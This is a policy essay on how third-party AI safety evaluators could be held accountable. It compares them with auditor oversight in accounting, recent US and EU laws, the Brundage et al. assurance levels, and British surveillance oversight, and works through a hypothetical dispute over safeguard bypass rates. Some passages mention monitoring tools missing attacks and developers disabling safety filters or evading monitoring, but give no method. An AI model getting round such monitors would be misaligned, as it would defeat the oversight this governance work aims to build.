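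### How American accounting moved from peer review to a public board

Financial auditing has much the same problem as AI evaluation. The audited company hires and pays the auditor, but investors rely on the result. The United States has tried both peer review and public inspection as remedies.

From 1977, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own association, ran a peer review programme for firms that audited listed companies. About every three years, another accounting firm examined each firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits. The reviewing firm then gave a clean, modified or adverse opinion, which the public could read.

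The programme lost much of its credibility after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. At about the same time, Deloitte gave its rival Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean peer review. Any review of a sample can miss one disastrous audit, but the timing made the big firms appear lenient with one another.

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the board, appoints its members and approves its budget. Exactly two of the five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority, though many of the board's inspectors are experienced accountants.

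The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. It can fine firms, revoke their registration and bar individuals from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm cannot punish the board by withholding money.

The board publishes the faults its inspectors find in individual audits, usually without naming the client, but keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private for a year. If the firm fixes the problem in that time, the criticism stays private permanently. This gives firms a strong reason to improve, but investors learn less about them.

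The board is less secure than its powers suggest. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could remove the board's members at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped this provision after its parliamentarian found that it broke the rules for budget bills, but a future Congress could try again.

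### What the accounting studies found

Researchers have compared the two systems partly by studying how audit firms' clients behave. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that audit firms gained clients after receiving clean peer review opinions and lost clients after receiving modified or adverse ones. The paper concluded that the reviews had given credible information about the quality of audit firms, even though the reviewers belonged to the same profession. The result shows that clients believed the opinions, but it is weaker evidence that the opinions were right.

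Lennox and Pittman (2010) extended this work to the new system in *Auditing the Auditors*. They found no sign that clients treated the board's inspection reports as useful information about audit quality, and argued that the public knew less about audit firms after the change. This may be because peer reviewers gave an overall opinion, whereas the board lists faults in the audits it chose to inspect. It tends to choose risky audits, so readers cannot work out how often the firm makes mistakes overall.

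*When the PCAOB Talks, Who Listens?* (Abbott, Gunny and Zhang, 2013) found, by contrast, that clients of small audit firms were more likely to dismiss an auditor after inspectors had criticised it for missing errors in a client's accounts. The two studies conflict on whether clients pay attention to inspection reports. Clients may do so only when the fault is serious and easy to understand.

Other studies examined the audits themselves. Some countries did not let the board's inspectors in, so *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in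 other ways, so the comparison is imperfect.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) compared companies that inspections began to affect at different times. They found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the new system applied to it, presumably because they trusted the figures more. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Act, and that these tended to be the worse ones. The Act changed many other rules at once, so we cannot attribute all of these effects to inspection.

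Inspection probably improved auditors' work, but clients learned less from the published inspection reports than they had from the old peer review opinions. A public authority for AI evaluators could try to get both benefits by inspecting files and publishing an overall grade.

Accounting may have coped with losing 600 firms because thousands remained. AI evaluation has far fewer firms, so a developer whose evaluator received a bad grade might have no better one to switch to, and researchers would have too few evaluators to tell whether the inspections were working.

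### Proposals to accredit AI auditors

The idea of borrowing from accounting predates the current interest in frontier models. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold algorithm developers accountable, and that much depended on the institutional arrangements around audits, including who got access and what happened afterward. Among other arrangements, they discussed an oversight board for auditors.

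*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) drew on interviews with ten leading figures in algorithmic auditing and a survey of 152 people in the field. It recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, and disclosure of key findings so that peers could review them. It also recommended formal evaluation of auditors, but only "potentially" their accreditation. The paper dealt mostly with systems that make decisions about people, such as hiring software.

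*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Andrew Freedman's policy nonprofit Fathom, makes a more commercial case. According to the paper, companies that buy AI systems cannot tell which evaluators are competent, so they rely on personal networks and call one of a few familiar names. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would build accreditation first. He said a client can read impressive LinkedIn profiles without learning whether those people have ever done this kind of work.

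Fathom wants accreditation for organisations and individuals, along with codes of conduct, standards of practice and clearer rules on liability. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN describes accreditors as a layer above the evaluators that makes sure everyone follows the same rules. The comparison with accounting is weakest on technical standards, since a financial auditor tests a company's books against published accounting principles. Rumman Chowdhury, by contrast, told Fathom that she helps the client define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time".

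An accreditor could therefore check an evaluator's independence, staff and record-keeping today, but it would struggle to judge whether the tests were adequate. Fathom itself lists measurement science among the things the field still lacks. Accreditation would still help buyers rule out firms with no relevant experience, but buyers might wrongly take it as proof that the tests are sound.

Fathom also has a stake in the laws based on its ideas. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes an earlier version of that bill, names Fathom as the bill's source, and CNBC reports that Fathom helped draft the federal FRONTIER Act.

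### Illinois: an audit without a regulator for auditors

Most recent AI laws regulate developers and require less of evaluators than one might assume. Of the three states with frontier AI safety laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, which include following its own published framework, but does not have to test a model.

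The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The audit report must list the staff involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods used, and the lead auditor must sign it.

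The Act does not require the auditor to register, and no official inspects its work. The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to the developer. State officials receive the report only after the developer has made the redactions the law allows, so an attorney general who suspected careless auditing would have to start from the redacted version.

### California: a register and an optional designation

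Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditors in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Applicants submit their procedures and any accreditations they hold, but do not have to pass a competence test.

AB 1405 has the most detailed rules of conduct of any of these texts. An auditor may not audit its own work or take an assignment with a conflict of interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Individuals may not negotiate for employment with the audited company during the audit. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during an assessment would have broken this rule if the assessment had counted as a covered audit. Legislators dropped an earlier ban on joining the company within a year of the audit.

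Anyone may report misconduct through the state's website, and an auditor may not punish its employees for doing so. The Government Operations Agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants follow their profession's standards instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The Act does not provide for routine inspections.

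It may cover little of frontier evaluators' work at first. A covered audit is one that examines internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, and California does not require frontier developers to undergo independent audits. SecureBio's test of Astra, for example, would probably fall outside the definition.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the second law creates an optional status above ordinary registration. By 2028 the same agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending them that take account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Designated organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and relevant changes in their funding.

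SB 813 would not require developers to hire a designated evaluator, and the office of the bill's author, Sen. McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary. An evaluator that lost its designation would lose a mark of quality, but the bill would not stop it from working.

### The FRONTIER Act: a federal licence

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would go much further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

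The bill would require large frontier developers to have an annual compliance audit on terms almost identical to those in Illinois, and the auditor would not need a licence. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safety measures are good enough, which is a harder question than whether they followed their own rules.

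To get a licence, a verifier would have to show the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just the company it assesses. It would also have to submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how its methods will keep up with the technology. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences.

Verifiers would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer could not edit the report before officials saw it, which is a clear improvement on the Illinois approach. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

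The Under Secretary could read the unredacted report and its supporting files on request, and could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. This is the closest any of the texts comes to inspection of finished work. But the bill's section on verifiers sets no regular schedule for such checks and does not require a different verifier to do them.

The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in the same section apply only to developers. The penalty for a verifier is losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, among other things, the verifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified failed to meet the bill's safety standard. In the last case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy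 that the developer failed to carry out.

That exception is fair, since a verifier cannot force a developer to follow its advice. But it gives verifiers a reason to list every weakness they can think of, in case one later causes a disaster. Officials would then have to find the serious warnings among many defensive ones.

### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The developer must check that evaluators have relevant expertise and technical skill, secure systems and an agreement to protect confidential information. The Code creates no body to license or inspect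 evaluators.

The White House accord of September 2026 contains even less. Its call for an independent evaluator is voluntary, although CNBC reports that President Trump described the one-page document as "morally binding". The table compares what the six texts require of the evaluator; for the FRONTIER Act, it covers only licensed verifiers.

| Text | Admission | Independence | Reporting | Inspection | Penalty for the evaluator | Liability |
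|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | Optional state designation | Free from the assessed company's control; no payment tied to results | Yearly, to the agency and legislature | No routine inspection | Suspension or loss of designation | No immunity |
| AB 1405 (California) | Compulsory registration from 2029 | No conflicting interests, self-review or job talks during an audit | To the audited company | Investigation after a complaint | Removal; referral to the attorney general | No special rule |
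| SB 315 (Illinois) | None | No financial interest on either side; no payment tied to results | To the developer, which publishes a redacted version | None | None | No special rule |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer checks qualifications | Evaluator must be independent | Mainly through the developer | None | None | No special rule |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal licence | From the whole AI industry | To government and developer together, at least every six months | Access to files; further assessments on order | Loss of licence | Immunity with one narrow exception |
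| White House accord | None | The word "independent" | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Who pays when an evaluator gets it wrong

Lawsuits are another way to hold evaluators to account, and they don't depend on a regulator's willingness to act. Unless a law sets a special rule, ordinary contract and negligence law applies. A developer could sue an auditor that had not done the work it promised. Injured members of the public would probably find it harder to sue, because they would first have to show that the auditor owed a duty to people other than its client.

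Evaluators worry about uncertain liability. Fathom argues that open-ended liability discourages new firms from entering the field and gives insurers little basis for setting prices. Fathom says the aim is clarity, not protection for shoddy work. Brown would like insurance designed for AI auditors.

The FRONTIER Act still gives shoddy work a good deal of protection. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is a claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence".

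Suppose a verifier carelessly overlooks a broken monitoring system, and an AI agent then destroys $2 billion worth of property without hurting anyone. The owners could not sue the verifier. This would be true even if it had known about the fault and hidden it, because the exception does not cover property damage. The verifier could lose its licence, but that would not compensate the owners.

There is a reasonable argument for some protection from liability. A $2 billion verdict would bankrupt any nonprofit evaluator, and the risk of one might deter the best evaluators from applying for a licence. But Congress could address this by requiring insurance and capping damages, which would keep careless evaluators liable up to the cap.

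According to CalMatters, one earlier version of SB 813 would have led courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. That would have given developers a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

### To whom government evaluators answer

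A state institute has no licence that a regulator could withdraw, so it has to be held accountable through its place in government. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff answer to the department's senior officials and through them to the Secretary of State, who answers to Parliament. A parliamentary committee can question ministers and officials in public, and the National Audit Office can examine how the department spends its money.

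These forums have power over budgets and careers, which critics of private evaluators lack. But like other lay overseers, they would need outside experts to judge whether a test was sound. Freedom of information law helps only a little because it has exemptions for national security and commercial interests, and most frontier evaluations involve at least one of these.

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which the European Parliament can question about the Office's work. The Office enforces the rules for developers and assesses their models. If it also inspected private evaluators, it would be judging organisations whose results might contradict its own.

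Ministers who hope to attract AI companies may not welcome an alarming report about one of them. The FRONTIER Act's licensing official would face the same pressure, because the Secretary of Commerce appoints him or her.

### Capture, expertise and outdated rules

Critics of licensing fear that an industry will come to control its regulator. The accounting board had trouble of this kind when KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let it improve the files beforehand. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams. The SEC was still able to punish the firm once the scheme came to light, but no one has that power over AI evaluators today.

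SB 813 gives the AI industry a role by requiring the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the two California bills. The companies may prefer clear rules, so their support does not show that the laws are weak, but neither law requires them to hire a third-party evaluator.

Lawmakers can guard against capture by limiting the industry's seats on a board, funding the board through a levy and restricting moves between inspectors and the firms they inspect. The FRONTIER Act would also require the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. This would give legislators a source of information other than the licensing official.

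A second objection is that public authorities lack the expertise to judge evaluators. This is a reasonable concern, because a regulator would compete with developers and evaluators for scarce staff. But an inspector checks a sample of finished work and does not need to repeat every test. The accounting board, which is formally outside the government, can also pay more than the civil service.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state estimated annual costs of $5 million to $10 million for a July 2025 version of the bill. That could pay for a number of good specialists, but the enacted law mainly requires the agency that runs California's register to process registrations and investigate complaints. Unless the agency also recruits people who can read an evaluation file, it will be better at catching undeclared conflicts of interest than bad science.

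The third worry is that rules will keep poor methods in use. A regulation requiring SWE-bench Pro, the programming test that OpenAI recommended and soon dropped, would have been out of date almost immediately. Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods and revoke the licences of those whose work proves unreliable, without writing any single test into law.

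This answers the worry about statutes well, but the worry about licences less well. A verifier would have to follow the plan officials had approved, and could lose its licence for a departure that materially impaired its work. A sensible official would not punish an improvement, but a cautious verifier might still keep using an approved test it no longer believed in, to avoid having to explain a change to the people who control its licence. Quick approval of minor changes would help.

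Competition also depends on having enough verifiers. If only three had licences and each was busy with a different developer, officials would hesitate to remove one even if its work was poor. The accounting profession has a similar problem because Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest firms to four, which made the loss of another much harder to accept. A regulator with so few verifiers needs penalties short of removal, such as fines, compulsory retesting or a ban on new clients. The FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers does not provide for fines against them and leaves much of the rest to later regulations.

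## Designs that combine expert review with public oversight

To penalise a careless evaluator, a public authority needs someone who can tell that the work was careless. Brundage and colleagues think probably only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models, and many experts have ties to developers. The public has the strongest claim to an explanation but cannot see the confidential evidence or easily assess it.

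In several designs, experts examine the evidence in confidence, and people who answer to the public decide what should follow. Those decision-makers depend on the experts, so they also need a way to notice when the experts are wrong or too close to the AI company.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published a detailed design of this kind in January 2026. The 48 authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so evaluators helped design the system that would oversee them.

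The design uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. AALs do not grade safety, so an audit at a high level could establish with great confidence that a company's protections are very poor.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, its reasoning text and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
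| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training records, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in anything they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any system, process or decision they choose | Deception that disables the monitoring tools or involves several parties |
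| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all computing, plus buildings and hardware at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

For example, a developer might switch off a safety filter for one large customer. Auditors at AAL-1 would test the standard version and miss the change. At AAL-2, they might find it if their sample included that customer's version. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 should flag it, and auditors at AAL-4 should notice it even if the developer had tried to falsify its records.

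Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, but OpenAI's November pilots meet it only partly. Apollo has four months, which is long enough for AAL-2, but Transluce has only six weeks. AAL-2 also calls for interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff, and Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI authorises.

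Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend about $400 million a year, which suggests the estimates for the upper levels may be much too low, unless that sum covers much more than audits.

The rules for auditors also get stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires little more than ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client. AAL-3 is the first level at which the money must come from someone other than the audited company, and the first at which an oversight body receives the unredacted report and inspects the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult today, so the audits that companies can buy now are the ones in which auditors would be least accountable to outsiders.

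### Different reports for different readers

Under this design, the company's board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full audit report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The company could publish this summary itself, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

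If an audit found that a monitoring tool missed one kind of attack, the board would read which kind it was and how the auditors got past the tool. The public summary might include only the fact that monitoring had a serious gap and the company's promise to close it by March. Attackers would learn little from this, but customers would know enough to ask in April whether the company had closed the gap.

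The auditor's statement that the summary is fair is hard to check, because only people with the full report could notice if the summary left out the gap, and most of them would work for the company or the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. They also suggest sending disputes over redaction to arbitration, which Transluce's pilot lacks. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference").

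### Lead auditors and their partners

Few evaluators have all the expertise that a broad audit requires. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect organisations to form consortia or to work as subcontractors under a lead auditor. A large professional services firm might run the audit and bring in specialists in biology and hacking. This arrangement also allows limited use of experts with ties to the industry. Someone who had recently left a developer could not lead an audit but could carry out one narrow technical task.

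When several organisations share an audit, each can blame another. If the biology specialists missed a danger, the lead auditor could say that it had relied on them, and the specialists could reply that the lead auditor had given them too narrow a task. Brundage and colleagues call this "accountability dilution". They would make the lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, and they think requiring a signature may help, as it has improved results in financial auditing. They concede that a lead auditor could still act as a front for a subcontractor that did all the work.

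### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

In an earlier proposal, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted to give much more power to a consortium of developers, evaluators and governments. Their list of outside evaluators, which they did not claim was complete, had only six names. They worried that evaluators would compete to be lenient if developers could choose among them.

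The consortium could have taken this choice away from developers. A developer would apply to train a new model, and the consortium would decide how much scrutiny the model needed. It would then assign parts of the evaluation to organisations certified for particular risks, and each would recommend approval or rejection. The consortium would also set prices, so that every important risk attracted some specialists. This might have required an exemption from American antitrust law.

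Gruetzemacher and colleagues also considered hiding evaluators' identities from developers, so that an evaluator could reject a model without risking future work. They doubted this was realistic, because the two groups know each other so well. Consortium members with a conflict of interest could take a passive role, with no vote on decisions or standards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still feared that developers or evaluators might turn the consortium into a lobbying group, or that it would write unenforceable standards.

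Nobody has built the consortium as proposed, but some similar, weaker arrangements exist. Governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. According to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the network has since refocused on the science of measurement and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI reports that the network completed this guide, its first for third-party evaluators, around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide may well improve evaluators' work, but an evaluator that ignores it faces no penalty.

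The consortium run by NIST, the American standards agency, began work in January 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that it now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its work includes promoting AI developed in the United States. NIST (2026) invited any organisation with relevant technical capabilities to apply, on a first-come, first-served basis. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had warned that a consortium built around one country's priorities would struggle to win cooperation from other countries.

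Singapore has come closer to the proposed certificates. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes an accreditation programme, planned for the third quarter of 2026, for firms that test AI systems in fields such as healthcare, finance and hiring. But none of these bodies appears to assign evaluators to frontier developers, which is the power that would have done the most to reduce developers' influence.

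### Secret evidence and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner

In British surveillance oversight, lay people make decisions about secret evidence with expert help. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, leads a group of serving and retired judges. They oversee how more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence agencies, use powers such as intercepting messages and hacking phones, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). Warrants need the judges' approval in advance, and inspectors from the Commissioner's office, IPCO, visit the agencies to check what they did.

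The judges are experts in law but seldom in technology, so a Technology Advisory Panel helps them. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes six members, three of them academics and three with backgrounds in defence or intelligence. They pass the strictest level of security vetting, and IPCO contracts each of them for 20 days a year. They explain technical matters to the judges and join inspections, where they help inspectors phrase questions or understand answers. Their advice cannot constrain a judge's decision, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*.

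The public learns about this work mainly from a yearly report, which the Prime Minister lays before Parliament. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* has chapters on errors and breaches, litigation and statistics. It also includes a report from the panel, which writes a classified version for ministers. The annual report reached Parliament in December 2025, so the public waited nearly two years to read about anything that went wrong in early 2024.

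Some entries show that an expert looked at a problem but not what the expert concluded. For example, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* says that the panel gave "crucial support" in investigating a serious compliance failure and helped inspectors with issues too secret to describe.

The compliance failure also shows how much overseers depend on the honesty of the agency they oversee. According to Computer Weekly, MI5, the domestic security service, knew by 2016 that it had problems handling some of the data it collected, but did not tell the home secretary or its overseers for years. After the problem came to light, inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 in 2019, with help from the panel. In June 2025 the BBC reported that MI5 had used false information to persuade IPCO to rewrite a critical report about MI5's handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent. IPCO said that MI5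 had misled it.

The panel has the legal power to demand documents but has never used it. Its chair, Muffy Calder, told Computer Weekly that the system works very well because it rests on trust. But MI5's conduct suggests that overseers should sometimes demand original records even when they have no particular suspicion.

MI5 has also influenced who oversees it. IPCO dropped its plan to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law who had worked with privacy groups, as its head of investigations after MI5 objected. A court later found that the Home Office had unfairly refused him security clearance. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's on-site staff could similarly let it influence who evaluates it.

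A body for AI evaluators could copy the better parts of this model, such as independent decision-makers, vetted advisers and regular public reports. It would also need a law that let it see developers' confidential evidence, because a private board can't compel a developer to explain itself the way a judge can compel an agency by refusing to approve a warrant.

### One dispute under a private contract

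A hypothetical dispute shows how the designs differ. A developer claims that fewer than 1% of disguised requests for hacking help get past its safeguards. Before the model's release, an evaluator makes 400 such requests, gets help with 60 of them (15%) and reports that the safeguards fail. The developer says that the test was faulty because the evaluator's version lacked a monitor that cuts off suspicious conversations, and that the records proving this are confidential because they would show attackers how the monitor works.

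One of the developer's engineers forgot to connect the monitor, and the evaluator never checked. With the monitor connected, 24 of the 400 requests would succeed (6%). The evaluator's figure is much too high, but the safeguards still fail more than six times as often as the developer claims. Somebody has to read the records and repeat the test to discover this. The times given for each design are guesses.

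Under a private contract, the evaluator and the developer's staff see the transcripts, and the developer decides whether the evaluator may see the monitor's records. This design is the fastest if the developer wants to know the truth, because the engineer connects the monitor and the evaluator repeats the test within days. But if the developer argues instead, negotiations might take six weeks, and the developer can release the model in the meantime.

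Unless the contract provides for arbitration, nobody else settles a dispute between the developer and the evaluator. The developer may also be able to redact the percentages in the evaluator's findings, so the public might read only that the evaluator found some weaknesses. The developer can decline to hire the evaluator again. The evaluator can complain publicly, within the limits of its contract, or sue if the developer has broken the contract.

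### The dispute before a confidential peer panel

The two sides could instead send the dispute to three experts whom neither side chose. The experts would sign confidentiality agreements and read the transcripts and records at the developer's offices. They would probably spot the missing monitor on the first day and ask for a new test. Finding and clearing suitable people would take longer than the review, so the process might last two months.

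If the developer withheld the records, the panel could draw an adverse inference and refuse to accept that the monitor had been missing. The developer would have good reason to cooperate, because the records would lower the figure from 15% to 6%.

The panel decides the technical question, but its finding binds the two sides only if they agreed beforehand to accept it. The public would see the experts' names and a short verdict that the test had overstated the problem but the safeguards still fell short of the developer's claim. The verdict might hurt both organisations' reputations, but the panel could not fine either of them or delay the release.

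### The dispute before a lay-majority board

A standing board might have five lay members and two experts, with the power to appoint technical advisers. The advisers see all the evidence and report what they found, how sure they are and what they could not check. The board reads their report and questions both sides of the dispute. Board members see the confidential records only if they have security clearance and the dispute depends on a particular document.

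The advisers would establish the 6% figure. The board would then consider questions that need no technical training, such as whether the evaluator should have confirmed which version it was testing and how far the developer's mistake excuses the evaluator. The board would also ask why the figure has to be secret. An attacker could do very little with the figure alone, so the board might well publish it while withholding the description of the monitor.

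This could take four months, including hearings. The board would publish a reasoned decision giving the figure and explaining who had made which mistake. It could reprimand the evaluator, require a correction or remove the evaluator from a list of approved evaluators. Unless a law gave it authority, however, the board would have power only over organisations that had agreed to its rules, and a developer that disliked the decision could leave.

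### The dispute before a public licensing body

Inspectors from a licensing body with broad legal powers could read even confidential records without the developer's agreement, though confidentiality would limit what they published. They could order a new test within two or three weeks. A final decision, with a hearing for the evaluator, might take nine months, and a court appeal could add another year.

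Officials would decide the case, subject to appeal. The published decision would leave out the details of the monitor. The body could fine the evaluator for failing to check the version, order it to review its other recent tests for the same mistake, or take away its licence if the body found a pattern. Any penalty for the developer's false claim would depend on a separate law about developers.

### Where each design is likely to fail

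| Design | Who sees the evidence | Who decides | Possible time | What the public learns | Strongest penalty for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | Evaluator and developer, with the developer controlling its own records | The two sides, or an arbitrator | Days to six weeks | Perhaps one vague sentence | No further work from that developer |
| Confidential peer panel | Three cleared experts | The experts, on the technical question only | Two months | A short verdict and the experts' names | Damage to its reputation |
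| Lay-majority board | Advisers see everything; cleared members see what they need | The board, after expert advice | Four months | The 6% figure and the reasons for the decision | Removal from an approved list |
| Public licensing body | Inspectors, by legal right | Officials, then a court on appeal | Weeks for a new test; nine months or more for a decision | A published decision without sensitive details | Loss of its licence |

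The private contract is likely to fail because the evaluator wants to evaluate the next model too. The evaluator might accept a sentence about weaknesses "in a test configuration", drop the figures and never insist on a new test. Nobody outside would know there had been a dispute.

A peer panel is more likely to find the truth but may describe it too gently, because the experts know the evaluator and may need its goodwill when their own work comes up for review. They could honestly call the affair a misunderstanding about versions, even though it also revealed a false safety claim. Requiring the panel to publish the corrected figure, unless it can explain why doing so would be dangerous, would make it harder to understate the problem.

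The lay board's weakness is that it depends on its advisers. If they overlooked the missing monitor, the board would publish the wrong figure. The board could occasionally give the same file to a second adviser who has not seen the first one's report, and compare the results. It should also have to disclose when it decides a technical question without advice. Computer Weekly understands that Leveson did not consult his panel before approving a secret order against Apple in January 2025, and the public could not have learned this from the order.

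A licensing body will probably be too slow. After nine months the developer may have replaced the model, and a decision about the old model's safeguards would protect few people. Publishing the new test result immediately and deciding on punishment later would avoid much of the harm.

Using all four designs might seem safest, but adding forums can make mistakes harder to catch. If each of n forums has an independent chance d of noticing the missing monitor, the chance that they all overlook it is

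(1 − d)^n

If one careful forum had a 50% chance of noticing a problem, four equally careful forums would all overlook it only 6% of the time. But if each assumed that the others had checked, and its chance of noticing fell to 15%, all four would overlook it 52% of the time, slightly more often than the single forum would. The result would be worse still if the board and the licensing body relied on the same adviser.

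Afterwards, it would be hard to find anyone to blame, because each party might have a truthful explanation. The evaluator could say that the peer panel had approved its methods, and the panel could say that nobody had asked it to check the version. The board could say that it had relied on its advisers, and the licensing body could say that it had been waiting for the board. The developer could say that it had cooperated with four separate reviews.

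One forum should therefore be responsible for the whole case and have a deadline for its decision, much as Brundage and colleagues make a lead auditor responsible for a whole audit. The other forums could supply evidence or hear appeals. Every forum should also list what it did not check. If the panel had written that it had not confirmed which version the evaluator tested, the board would have known to ask about it.
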